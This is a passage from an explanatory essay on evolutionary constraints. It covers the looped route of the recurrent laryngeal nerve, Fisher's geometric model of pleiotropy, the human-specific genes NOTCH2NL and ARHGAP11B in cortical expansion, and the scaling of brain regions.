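The neck then lengthens, and the heart and its arteries move down into the chest. *Morphology, topology and dimensions of the heart and arteries* records part of this descent in mouse embryos, where the arch of the aorta starts at the upper opening of the chest and gradually sinks towards the first gap between the ribs. The nerve is attached to the brain at one end and the larynx at the other, and it hooks under the arteries in between, so it has to grow longer as they descend.

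The two nerves take different paths because the embryo keeps different arteries on each side, as Washington State University's *Fate of the aortic arches and asymmetry of the recurrent laryngeal nerves* explains. On the left, the fourth artery becomes part of the arch of the aorta. The sixth becomes the ductus arteriosus, a vessel that lets blood bypass the lungs before birth and later shrinks to a ligament. The left nerve stays hooked under this vessel, deep in the chest. On the right, most of the sixth artery disappears and there is no fifth, so the nerve moves up to the fourth, which becomes the first part of the subclavian artery.

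### The delay in a giraffe

Estimating how much the detour delays signals to a giraffe's larynx requires knowing how fast giraffe nerves conduct them. *Sensorimotor responsiveness and resolution in the giraffe* reports measurements from the hind legs of four anaesthetised animals. The researchers stimulated the sciatic nerve at two points, recorded when a calf muscle responded, and divided the distance between the points by the difference in response times. The average speed was 50.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 20.

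If a direct nerve to the larynx of a very tall giraffe would be half a metre long, the detour adds about 4.5 m. The extra delay is then

4.5 m ÷ 50.4 m/s ≈ 0.09 seconds.

The stimulation may have missed the fastest fibres in such a large nerve. The researchers used the thickness of the fibres to estimate a top speed of 85 metres per second, which would cut the delay to about 0.05 seconds. The laryngeal nerve may also conduct at a different speed from a leg nerve. Its large, heavily myelinated fibres conduct faster than thin ones, which partly makes up for the nerve's length.

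In humans and giraffes, the left nerve has more thick fibres than the right, which may be why signals reach the two sides of the larynx at the same time. This difference may develop mainly after birth. Baratela and colleagues compared the two nerves in 15 human fetuses of 30 to 40 weeks and found no significant difference in cross-section.

In a planned movement such as swallowing, the brain can compensate for a predictable delay by sending the signal early, though it would have to adjust the timing as the animal's neck grew. It can't do this when food unexpectedly enters the airway, so a delay of 0.09 seconds could matter there. The giraffe researchers estimated that a simple reflex in the leg takes about 0.1 seconds, so the detour could nearly double the time of a similar reflex in the larynx. Nobody has shown that giraffes choke more often as a result.

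Giraffes also have weak voices. *Biomechanics of The Giraffe Larynx and Trachea* considers the length of the nerve as one of several factors, including airflow and the shape of the vocal folds. But the delay caused by a longer nerve should not, by itself, make a call quieter; it should only make the call start later.

### People with a direct nerve

Henry, Sanna and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve*, pooled 53 studies covering 33,571 right-side nerves and estimated that 0.7 per cent were direct. The estimate from dissected bodies was 1.4 per cent, which may be more accurate because surgeons have a limited view during an operation, but it comes from only 1,700 nerves. Two of the 20,006 left-side nerves were direct, both in people with situs inversus, in which the internal organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. Properzi, Yagnik and colleagues (2026), in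 *Surgical anatomy of the recurrent laryngeal nerve*, found 39 direct nerves on 4,974 right sides and none on the left.

Nearly nine in ten people with a direct right nerve also have an abnormal subclavian artery. *A Computed Tomography Study on the Prevalence of Lusorian Artery* describes how the fourth artery on the right disappears in the embryo, and the artery to the right arm grows from the far end of the aortic arch instead, usually crossing behind the oesophagus. The nerve then stays in the neck because no artery holds it down.

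The match between nerve and artery isn't perfect. According to *Intraoperative Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve Monitoring During Pediatric Cardiac and Thoracic Surgery*, the nerve sometimes loops round the abnormal artery in the chest. Direct nerves beside a normal artery have no clear explanation, and Henry and colleagues mention that surgeons may have mistaken other small nerves for them.

A direct nerve causes no symptoms of its own, although the abnormal artery can press on the oesophagus and make swallowing difficult. The main danger is that a surgeon who expects a looped nerve may damage a direct one.

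If this right-sided variant spread to a whole species, a direct nerve on the left would be no more likely to appear. The left nerve is caught under the aorta and the ductus arteriosus. To free it in the same way, an embryo would have to lose both the main channel that carries blood from the heart to the body and the vessel that diverts blood from its unused lungs. In people with situs inversus, the aorta arches to the right, so the left nerve can be direct, but the right nerve then has to loop round the aorta.

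The variant might even harm a giraffe. The right half of the larynx would receive its signals up to 0.09 seconds before the left half, unless the brain learned to delay them. A giraffe with one direct nerve could then be worse off than a giraffe with none, which would add a fitness valley to the developmental problem.

The nerve could conceivably grow in front of the arteries instead of behind them, or the superior laryngeal nerve could take over the remaining muscles. Neither change would require a different aorta. Yet no known four-limbed vertebrate has direct nerves on both sides, not even the giraffe or the ostrich.

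### What happens in horses

The best evidence that the long route can do harm comes from horses. *Asymmetric recurrent laryngeal nerve conduction velocities and dorsal cricoarytenoid muscle electromyographic characteristics* (Cercone, Hokanson and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 20 horses with normal throats. The researchers stimulated the fibres high in the neck, about 10 cm below the larynx, and timed the response of the muscle that opens the airway. The muscle responded 5 milliseconds after they stimulated the left nerve on its way up, but took 33 milliseconds when they stimulated it at the same level on its way down, because the signal had to go round the loop. The left loop therefore adds a delay of about 28 milliseconds, and the right one about 19.

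The last stretch of the left nerve also carried signals more slowly, at 41 metres per second against 53 on the right. In nine of the horses, the left muscle showed electrical activity typical of muscle that is losing its nerve supply. These horses seemed healthy, but many were probably in the early stages of recurrent laryngeal neuropathy, a disease in which the far ends of the nerve fibres degenerate. In severe cases the left side of the larynx can't open fully, so the horse makes a roaring noise when it gallops and can't take in enough air.

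Estimates of how common the disease is vary with how vets look for it. Boyko, Brooks and colleagues (2014), in *Genomic analysis establishes correlation between growth and laryngeal neuropathy in Thoroughbreds*, cite rates of 2 to 11 per cent in Thoroughbreds and 35 to 46 per cent in draft horses. McGivney, McGivney and colleagues (2025), in *A genome‐wide association study for recurrent laryngeal neuropathy in the Thoroughbred horse*, cite 15 to 19 per cent in Thoroughbreds. Damage is more common still under the microscope. *Yearling laryngeal function in Thoroughbreds that underwent a laryngoplasty differs from controls* cites studies that found it in 18 to 42 per cent of horses without symptoms. Cahalan and colleagues think most large horses have the disease to some degree.

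Length is a plausible cause. A nerve cell makes most of its proteins near its nucleus and has to move them along the fibre. In humans and small laboratory animals, the slowest of these proteins travel at most about a millimetre a day. At that speed they would take almost seven years to reach the end of a 2.5 m fibre. Large animals probably transport them faster, but a long fibre is still harder to supply. Cahalan and colleagues point out that among people with diabetes or HIV, taller patients have a higher risk of nerve damage.

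In horses, the disease mainly affects the longer left nerve, and it is rarely noticeable in ponies. Boyko and colleagues compared 282 affected Thoroughbreds with 268 unaffected ones and found a genetic correlation of 0.98 between the disease and height, where 1 would mean that the genetic influences on the two traits coincide completely. McGivney and colleagues estimated it at only 0.31 in 171 horses, mostly examined during exercise at one training yard. Their affected horses were on average 2 cm taller than the others, but they also found genetic risk factors that did not seem to act through height, including one near a gene that regulates myelin structure. Body size probably contributes to the disease, but how much is unclear, and the underlying cause is still unknown.

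None of this shows that the loop harms wild animals. People have bred horses for size and speed from wild ancestors about as big as ponies, and breeding for one trait can accidentally make a harmful one common. The disease matters mainly in hard exercise, and a wild horse that could not breathe while fleeing a predator would probably leave few offspring. The left nerve also differs from the right in more than length, since it bends around the pulsing aorta. A survey of laryngeal paralysis in wild giraffes, whose nerve is twice as long, would be a better test.

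In humans, the clearest harm from the nerve's route comes from modern surgery, which is too recent for natural selection to have acted on the risk. Surgeons who close a ductus arteriosus that has stayed open after birth work right beside the left nerve. *Incidence of vocal fold paralysis in infants undergoing ligation of patent ductus* (1996) reports that 6 of 68 infants had a paralysed left vocal fold after this operation.

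### Do the branches justify the route?

The nerve also supplies parts of the windpipe and oesophagus on its way up, and people who defend the loop as good design cite this. *The pararecurrent nerve in dogs, and sometimes people too* gives the embryonic reason, which is that those parts pass through the fourth to sixth pharyngeal arches, so the nerve of those arches supplies them as well as the larynx.

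The nerve's branches to the windpipe and oesophagus explain why some nerve should serve this region, but not why the signals for the larynx should go through the chest. A nerve is a bundle of separate fibres, and there is no benefit in sending the fibres for the larynx along with those for the windpipe and oesophagus. The two groups don't have to share a bundle either. Dogs have a separate pararecurrent nerve beside the recurrent one, and anatomists have dissected a human body with a similar extra nerve, which looped round the aorta and joined the network of nerves around the oesophagus.

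### Entrenchment

Like the folding of the optic cup, the pharyngeal arches are entrenched because many later structures depend on them. They contribute to the great arteries, the jaws, the small bones of the ear, the muscles of the face and throat, and the thymus, where some immune cells mature. A mutation that rearranged the arches enough to free the left nerve would probably also affect several of these. Some children lack a short stretch of chromosome 22. The loss disturbs the development of the arches, and many of these children have heart defects, a cleft palate or a weak immune system.

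The more features depend on an early structure, the less likely they are all to develop well when it changes. Suppose a mutation alters an early structure, and each later feature built on it has a 90 per cent chance of still developing well. If the chances are independent, all *k* features develop well with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 81 per cent for two features, 35 per cent for ten and 0.5 per cent for fifty. Real embryos can correct some disturbances, so the decline is probably less steep. Early features are usually the hardest to change because they tend to have the most built on them, but an early feature with few dependents could still change easily.

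Making the nerve longer affects very little else. It grows as the tissue around it stretches, and each extra centimetre of neck adds about two centimetres of nerve, which delays signals by about 0.4 milliseconds in a giraffe. If a slightly longer neck helped the animal reach more food or gave it some other advantage, the benefit could easily outweigh the delay. Selection could therefore favour every step towards the detour, even though nobody planning the whole route at once would choose it.

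The loop's presence in every living four-limbed vertebrate is only limited evidence that it is entrenched. A frog, a mouse or a human would gain almost nothing from a direct nerve, so selection for one would have been weak whether or not it could evolve. Long-necked species are a better test because they would gain more. Necks more than 10 m long evolved at least four times in the dinosaur group that includes *Supersaurus*, which would be strong evidence if we knew that all of these animals had looped nerves. But scientists infer the loop in dinosaurs partly from the belief that it is too entrenched to lose, so the dinosaurs can't also count as support for that belief. The human variant is stronger evidence because it shows that the arteries determine the nerve's route and that one side always has to carry the aorta.

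An engineer working on an adult animal would not need to alter the arches. Cahalan and colleagues describe an operation in which surgeons transplant a nerve from the neck into the paralysed muscle of a horse's larynx. This gives the muscle a new nerve supply that does not pass through the chest.

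## Why large changes to a brain usually do harm: pleiotropy and the genes that enlarged the human cortex

Rerouting the laryngeal nerve is difficult because many other structures also develop from the pharyngeal arches. Some genes are difficult to change for a similar reason, because they affect several traits. The mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, for example, damage the lungs and also make men infertile. When one gene or mutation affects several traits, biologists call it pleiotropy. A pleiotropic mutation can improve one trait and still lower fitness by making others worse. In a geometrical model that Ronald Fisher described in 1930, the chance that a mutation does harm increases with its size and with the complexity of the organism. If the model is right, a random change big enough to redesign a brain will almost certainly damage it.

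### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its *n* traits. Every trait has its best value at one point, the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains that a single mutation in this model can change every trait, an assumption known as universal pleiotropy.

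The blog post *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) works out the chance that a mutation helps. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let *z* be the organism's distance from the optimum and *r* the size of the mutation. Let *θ* be the angle between the mutation's direction and the direction of the optimum.
2. After the mutation, the square of the distance is *z*² − 2*zr* cos *θ* + *r*².
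3. The organism is therefore closer to the optimum than before only if cos *θ* is greater than *r*/2*z*.
4. For a random direction in ten or more dimensions, cos *θ* roughly follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*.

The chance that the mutation helps is then

*P* ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*)

where Φ, the normal cumulative distribution, gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For an organism at distance *z* = 1, the formula gives these chances:

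| Number of traits | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 44% | 21% |
| 100 | 48% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 6% | Less than one in 100 trillion |

The number of traits matters because, in a space with many dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of the optimum. A sideways step of 0.1 would increase the organism's distance from the optimum from 1 to 1.005, so a mutation of that size helps only if it also moves the organism more than about 0.005 towards the optimum. With ten traits, a typical random step of 0.1 moves it about 0.03 towards the optimum or away from it, so nearly half of all steps help. With 1,000 traits, the typical movement is only 0.003, so few steps help.

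### Kimura's correction and the cost of complexity

Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must evolve through very small mutations. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance usually eliminates small improvements, since a beneficial mutation's probability of escaping early loss is about twice its fitness advantage. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation, because they are more likely to help than large ones and, when they do help, more likely to survive than small ones.

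Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, combined this point with Fisher's geometry. Orr assumed that fitness falls along a bell curve with distance from the optimum, that harmful mutations never spread, and that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. On average, each new mutation then brings the population closer to the optimum by about

(2*r*²/*n*) × *M*(*x*) × *z*, with *x* = *r*√*n* / 2*z*

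where *M*(*x*) is 0.5 when *x* is 0 and falls towards 0 as *x* increases. Progress is fastest when *x* is a little over 0.9. At distance 1, the best size for a mutation is therefore about 0.6 with ten traits but only about 0.06 with 1,000.

Orr found that the rate of adaptation declines at least as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of traits, a much steeper decline than Fisher's analysis had suggested. For mutations of size 0.1 at distance 1 from the optimum, going from ten traits to 1,000 reduces the share of mutations that help by a factor of 7.7. The average helpful mutation is also 17 times less beneficial, and so 17 times less likely to escape early loss. Those that spread move the population only one-sixteenth as far toward the optimum. Together these effects slow adaptation about 2,000-fold.

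More complex organisms take smaller steps towards a fixed optimum, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that they take larger steps when the optimum keeps moving. Helpful mutations take longer to arise in more complex organisms, so the optimum has moved further away by the time one occurs, and larger steps are useful.

### Most genes seem to affect few traits

Orr's penalty is largest if every mutation affects every trait. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, objects that nobody can test this assumption, because an effect that researchers fail to find might always be too small to detect. Researchers can, however, count the effects that they do find. In 2010 Wang, Liao and Zhang did this for yeast, nematode worms and mice. Most genes affected only a few of the traits examined, while a few genes affected many. Studies of natural genetic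 differences show the same pattern:

| What researchers studied | Traits examined | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast with one gene deleted: cell shape | 279 | 7 |
| Worms with one gene silenced: early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mice with one gene disabled: form and function | 308 | 6 |
| Natural variants in mice: skeleton | 70 | 6 |
| Human genes with at least one known effect | 558 | 5 |

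The effects also form modules, in which a group of genes mainly affects one group of related traits. Wang, Liao and Zhang found that real networks of genes and traits were far more modular than versions with randomly shuffled links. If a mutation affects only ten traits in an organism with 1,000, the relevant *n* in Fisher's formula is 10, and a mutation of size 0.1 helps 44 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent. Complex species are still at a disadvantage if their mutations affect more traits than those of simple species, but the disadvantage is smaller than in Orr's model.

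Orr also assumed that a mutation has the same total size however many traits it affects. Wang, Liao and Zhang instead let the total size grow in proportion to *n*ᵇ, where *n* is now the number of traits the mutation affects. The factor *r*²/*n* in Orr's equation then changes as *n*²ᵇ⁻¹. If *b* is 0, as Orr assumed, this factor falls as 1/*n*. If *b* is above 0.5, the factor rises with *n* while *M*(*x*) falls, so adaptation is fastest at an intermediate degree of pleiotropy. Measured values of *b* were about 0.60 for the shape of yeast cells and, in a later study, 0.72 for the plant thale cress. Moderately pleiotropic mutations can therefore speed up adaptation, because the occasional one that moves many traits in a useful direction brings a large benefit.

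These measurements almost certainly miss many small effects. Suppose that a 1 per cent change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1 per cent. According to Zhang, selection in a population of a million can then act on a change of only 0.001 per cent, which almost no experiment could detect. In a population of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, which is still too small for most methods. Paaby and Rockman note in *The many faces of pleiotropy* that researchers use "pleiotropy" in different senses, which makes their counts hard to compare.

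Christodoulaki, Nolte and colleagues (2022) studied pleiotropy in fruit flies without having to measure every trait. In *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects*, they mixed populations that had adapted to the same new environment through different genes, then tracked how the frequencies of the variants changed. The genetic changes that had helped the flies adapt also had measurable harmful effects on fitness, which came from many places in the genome, each with a weak effect. So pleiotropy can be more widespread than the counts suggest and still allow adaptation.

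### What data from 2025 and 2026 show

Human disease genes are often pleiotropic. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, analysed 100,526 genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many people for variants linked to a disease or trait. Of the 8,285 genes linked to any disease, 64 per cent were linked to at least two. The number of diseases linked to each gene is still rising as studies get larger, so these counts are too low.

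Individual variants have narrower effects than whole genes. Only a third of the independent genetic signals in the study were linked to more than one disease. When a variant affected several diseases, it changed the risk of all of them in the same direction in 92.5 per cent of cases. Reversing a harmful variant of this kind would therefore lower the risk of several diseases at once. One of the best-known risk variants for Alzheimer's disease, in the gene *APOE*, is an exception because it lowers the risk of macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. Such conflicts were more common among the most pleiotropic variants, so some may have gone unnoticed because too few traits have been studied.

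More drastic mutations seem to change more traits. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 6 per cent of the genes behind inherited human disorders affected a single category of trait. In two collections of association studies, which mostly detect common variants with mild effects, 60 and 41 per cent of genes did. The data sets classify traits differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Highly pleiotropic genes were under stronger selection against mutations than other genes, but also showed more signs of recent beneficial change.

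Genes active in the brain appear to affect more traits than average. In *Determinants of pleiotropy and monotonic gene dosage responses across human traits*, Kazem, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used data from about 500,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database, to test whether gene deletions and duplications were linked to any of 43 traits, including cognitive ability, mental health, body measurements and blood tests. Deletions and duplications of brain genes were linked to more of these traits than deletions and duplications of other genes, including traits outside the brain. Stronger selection against mutations in brain genes explains part of the difference, but some of it remained after the researchers accounted for this.

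Comparisons between species give Fisher's model partial support. Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, estimated the harm done by mutations that change an amino acid in a protein. In mammals, 22 to 47 per cent of such mutations lowered fitness by at least 1 per cent, compared with no more than 5.4 per cent in insects and birds. Lin and colleagues suggest complexity and population size as causes, but the mice and flycatchers in the study had similar long-term population sizes, and a mouse is not obviously much more complex than a bird.

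Fisher's model does better when applied to individual genes. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026) compared genes in mice, fruit flies and yeast, using features such as a gene's activity and its number of connections to other genes to gauge how many traits it influences. Adaptation was slower in the more complex species, but within each genome it tended to be fastest in genes under intermediate constraint, much as Wang, Liao and Zhang's calculation implies. The evidence for modules is less consistent. *Predicting natural variation in the yeast phenotypic landscape with machine learning* reports that 40 per cent of 1,271 yeast genes linked to traits were pleiotropic, but that only a few groups of genes jointly affected several traits.

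### How a spare copy escapes pleiotropy

Gene duplication can free a gene from conflicting demands. Zhang gives the example of RNASE1, a mammalian enzyme that breaks down two forms of RNA. Breaking down single-stranded RNA helps to digest food, and breaking down double-stranded RNA probably helps to defend against viruses. In an ancestor of a leaf-eating monkey, an accident duplicated the gene. One copy kept its activity against double-stranded RNA, while the other became better at digesting single-stranded RNA in the monkey's acidic small intestine. This second copy acquired nine amino acid changes, each of which reduced its activity against double-stranded RNA. Selection would have opposed those changes if there had been only one copy of the gene.

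The human brain may have benefited from the same kind of escape. It has tripled in size since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, according to *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels*. Much of the growth was in the cortex, whose neurons come from dividing embryonic cells called progenitors. Apical progenitors line the fluid-filled hollow inside the developing brain, and basal progenitors divide farther out. The number of neurons depends heavily on how long these cells keep multiplying. If every progenitor goes through one extra round of dividing into two progenitors before producing neurons, the final number of neurons doubles.

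One gene family, *NOTCH2NL*, prolongs this multiplication. It arose from an incomplete copy of *NOTCH2*, which encodes a receptor that cells use to communicate. According to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, the copied segment is about 70,000 DNA letters long but includes only the first part of *NOTCH2*'s protein-coding sequence. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only non-working versions of *NOTCH2NL*. *Keeping the balance* suggests that a defective copy became functional again in the human lineage and then multiplied. Humans now have three working versions, *NOTCH2NLA*, *B* and *C*, whose proteins differ by only a few amino acids.

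The shortened protein works because it lacks the parts that would hold it in the cell membrane and pass a signal inside, a loss described in *The Control of Cortical Folding*. It still binds to DLL1, a protein that activates Notch receptors on neighbouring cells but inhibits those on its own cell. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* explains that NOTCH2NL interferes with this inhibition, so the cell receives a stronger Notch signal and remains a progenitor for longer.

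A mutation that strengthened the original *NOTCH2* gene could have had the same effect on the cortex, but it would probably have disturbed other organs too. Faults in *NOTCH2* can cause Alagille syndrome, which affects the liver, heart and kidneys. The NOTCH2NL protein seems to occur only in the developing brain. In Fisher's model, the new gene could therefore change while affecting far fewer traits.

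### Experiments on NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B

In 2018 researchers used electric pulses to insert *NOTCH2NL*, a gene mice lack, into cortical cells of mouse embryos on day 13.5 of development. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* reports that 48 hours later the treated cortex had more dividing basal progenitors but no more dividing apical ones. In another team's experiment, described in *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, *NOTCH2NLB* increased the number of progenitors near the cavity inside the mouse brain but had no effect on basal ones. The proteins used in the two experiments are so similar that the results probably differ because of the methods. When the second team added the gene to progenitors grown from human embryonic stem cells, the cells were more likely to keep dividing, and each one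 eventually produced more neurons.

*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that human cortical organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, produced neurons too early when researchers disabled two of the *NOTCH2NL* genes. The organoids were also smaller than normal, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*. Mouse organoids with an added *NOTCH2NL* gene produced neurons later than usual.

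The other well-studied gene, *ARHGAP11B*, is a partial copy of *ARHGAP11A* that arose after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification of Basal Radial* attributes its new function to a single-letter DNA change that altered how cells splice the gene's RNA. The resulting protein has a new end section and lacks the biochemical activity of the original. If the same change had occurred in the only copy of *ARHGAP11A*, the cell would probably have lost the original function.

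Researchers have tested *ARHGAP11B* in several species:

- Mouse embryos that received the gene on day 13.5 had a larger share of basal progenitors two days later, and in some the normally smooth cortex developed folds.
- In ferrets, which have a folded cortex, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found a marked increase in basal radial glia, the type of basal progenitor that biologists consider most important for a large cortex. The ferrets also produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex.
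- Chimpanzee organoids that received the gene had twice as many basal progenitors. When researchers blocked the gene's function in human organoids, the number fell to the chimpanzee level.

The chimpanzee and human experiments appear in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*. The researchers also disabled both *ARHGAP11A* and *ARHGAP11B* in human organoids and then restored one gene at a time. Only the lack of *ARHGAP11B* reduced the number of basal radial glia.

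The organoid experiments are the best evidence that these genes helped to enlarge the human cortex, because they test both adding a gene to tissue that lacks it and removing it from tissue that has it. They measure progenitors and early neurons, so they cannot show how much either gene contributed to adult brain size or whether the extra neurons improved thinking. The genes' effects may also be stronger in animal experiments than they were in human ancestors, because researchers often make an added gene far more active than it would naturally be.

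After the *NOTCH2NL* genes first became active, mutations reduced the amount of protein they produce. In Fisher's model, a large helpful mutation often overshoots in some traits, and smaller mutations then correct it. The reduction fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that selection for a better balance caused it.

### The unstable region around NOTCH2NL

The new copies also created a risk of harmful mutations. The three working *NOTCH2NL* genes lie in a part of chromosome 1 called 1q21.1, among many other stretches of DNA that are nearly identical to one another. When the body makes eggs and sperm, matching chromosomes line up and exchange segments. Similar sequences at different positions can line up by mistake, and the exchange then removes the DNA between them from one chromosome and adds it to the other. The resulting deletions and duplications often begin and end within *NOTCH2NLA*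 and *NOTCH2NLB*.

In UK Biobank, about one person in 3,700 has a deletion in this region and about one in 2,300 has a duplication. Both are linked to autism and schizophrenia. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* cites rates of 72 per cent for an unusually small head among people with a deletion, and 42 per cent for an unusually large head among people with a duplication. These rates may overstate the typical effect if researchers found these people because they were ill.

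The deletions and duplications that change head size include other genes besides *NOTCH2NL*, so they don't establish that *NOTCH2NL* controls head size in living people. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* attributes the changes directly to the loss or gain of the gene, whereas *1q21.1 distal copy number variants are associated with cerebral and cognitive alterations* calls it a candidate. Some evidence supports a role for the gene, since the areas of cortex with the largest changes overlap with those where *NOTCH2NLA* and *NOTCH2NLC* are most active before birth. However, association studies have not linked common variants in this part of the genome to brain volume or cortical surface area. They may have missed a link because the standard reference sequence for it was faulty for years.

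*A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* describes another candidate, *NBPF14*, a human-specific gene that lies between the usual breakpoints and also influences cortical progenitors. The number of gene copies lost is another reason for caution. People normally have six working *NOTCH2NL* genes, three on each copy of chromosome 1. A deletion that fuses *NOTCH2NLA* with *NOTCH2NLB* leaves five, a loss of one sixth, while a gene between the breakpoints that is normally present once on each chromosome loses half its copies. *NOTCH2NL* might still be responsible if development is very sensitive to its amount, but a neighbouring gene could easily matter as much.

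This instability lowers the average fitness of the species only slightly, however serious it is for the people affected. Deletions and duplications together occur in about 0.07 per cent of UK Biobank participants. Even if none of these people had children, average fitness would fall by about 0.07 per cent. The true proportion of carriers is probably higher, because the database contains few people with severe conditions. Selection could still favour the duplicated genes if they raised everyone else's fitness by a few tenths of a per cent.

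### Does pleiotropy forbid a redesign?

The growth of the human brain shows that pleiotropy slows large changes but does not prevent them. They take a long time because they require either an accident, such as a gene duplication, or mutations with tolerable side effects.

An engineer who understood the genes involved could choose the direction of a change, whereas a random mutation is less likely to point in a useful direction the more traits there are. In Fisher's model, a change of size *r* helps if cos *θ* is greater than *r*/2*z*, whatever the number of traits. A change big enough to cover the whole distance to the optimum (*r* = *z*) would therefore improve the organism if it pointed anywhere within 60 degrees of the right direction. With 1,000 traits, a random mutation would practically never do so, but an engineer's choice would only have to be roughly right. That choice becomes less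 reliable the more side effects remain unknown. Tsepilov and colleagues' rising counts suggest that many remain unknown, and Kazem and colleagues' results suggest that brain genes have more side effects than most genes.

Engineers could also reduce the side effects in the ways that evolution has. Over 80 per cent of the yeast genes in one study that Zhang describes showed signs that changes in regulation had reduced such conflicts, for example by making a gene less active in conditions where it does harm. This method is not always precise, because single-letter changes in the regulatory DNA of fruit flies can have large effects on where and how strongly a gene is active, as Li and colleagues point out. Adding a spare copy of a gene may be safer. Several three-letter codes specify the same amino acid, so an engineer could write the copy's DNA differently without changing the protein, which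 would avoid the misalignments that make 1q21.1 unstable.

A spare copy of a gene cannot prevent side effects that follow from the intended change itself. Zhang distinguishes two ways one mutation can affect several traits. Some mutations in the gene *CRYAB* damage the eye and the heart separately, because the gene does different work in each. A copy for each organ could solve that problem. The sickle-cell mutation deforms red blood cells, which then block small blood vessels and damage many organs, so all the later harm follows from the first effect. Enlarging the cortex also has effects that follow from the first change, because a larger cortex needs more energy and a larger skull, and other parts of the brain may have to grow with it.

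## Do the parts of the brain have to grow together?

Enlarging one region of the brain raises energy use much more if the rest of the brain has to grow with it. Suppose an animal would benefit if a region that makes up a tenth of its brain were 50 per cent larger. If that region can grow alone, the whole brain grows by 5 per cent. In humans, whose brains use about 20 per cent of the body's energy, this would raise total energy use by about 1 per cent. If every region has to grow by 50 per cent, the increase is about 10 per cent, and selection might never favour the change.

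Biologists call brain evolution concerted when the parts of a brain change size together, and mosaic when they change separately. They often use the same terms for rival explanations. In the concerted explanation, the regions share a developmental programme that makes it hard to enlarge one alone. In the mosaic explanation, each region can vary by itself, and selection keeps the sizes matched where regions work together.

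### Predicting a region from the whole brain

Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, studied 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (such as shrews and hedgehogs). They compared the sizes of brain regions, from the medulla just above the spinal cord to the forebrain, with the size of the whole brain. According to Willemet (2012), in *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures*, brain size accounted for more than 96 per cent of the variance in region sizes. The main exception was the region that deals with smell.

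The regions do not keep the same proportions. They follow allometric scaling, a regular relation between the size of a part and the size of the whole, usually a power law:

size of region = *k* × (size of brain)ᵃ

If the exponent *a* is above 1, the region takes up a larger share of bigger brains. The neocortex does this, while the medulla's share shrinks. Finlay and Darlington found that the regions that finish producing neurons latest in the embryo grow most as brains get bigger, a rule biologists call "late equals large". The order in which regions finish was much the same in all the mammals for which they had data. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any mental ability would most likely enlarge the whole brain, apart from the smell regions.

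Even if brain size explains 96 per cent of the variance in a region's size, the region can still differ substantially from its predicted size, because mammal brains vary so much in size. Suppose one standard deviation in the region's size across species is a factor of ten. The unexplained 4 per cent then corresponds to a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.6. In roughly one species in twenty, the region would be more than 2.5 times its predicted size or less than 40 per cent of it. Willemet notes that Finlay and Darlington regarded two- to threefold differences as consistent with their hypothesis. A visual area three times the expected size could matter a great deal to an animal.

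### Why a longer schedule favours late regions

Progenitor cells double in number each time they all divide into two more progenitors instead of producing neurons. Consider two regions that each start with 1,000 progenitors. One stops doubling after 10 rounds and the other after 15. Now let evolution stretch the whole schedule by 20 per cent:

| | Early region | Late region |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of doubling, original schedule | 10 | 15 |
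| Progenitors at the end | 1.0 million | 33 million |
| Rounds of doubling, stretched schedule | 12 | 18 |
| Progenitors at the end | 4.1 million | 262 million |
| Growth | 4 times | 8 times |

A single change has enlarged both regions, but the late one has gained twice as much. If a region's progenitors double *n* times and the schedule stretches by a factor *s*, the region grows by a factor of 2ⁿ⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾. The late region's growth factor is therefore always the early region's raised to the power 15/10, or 1.5. A stretched schedule produces a power law whose exponent depends only on the relative timing of the two regions.

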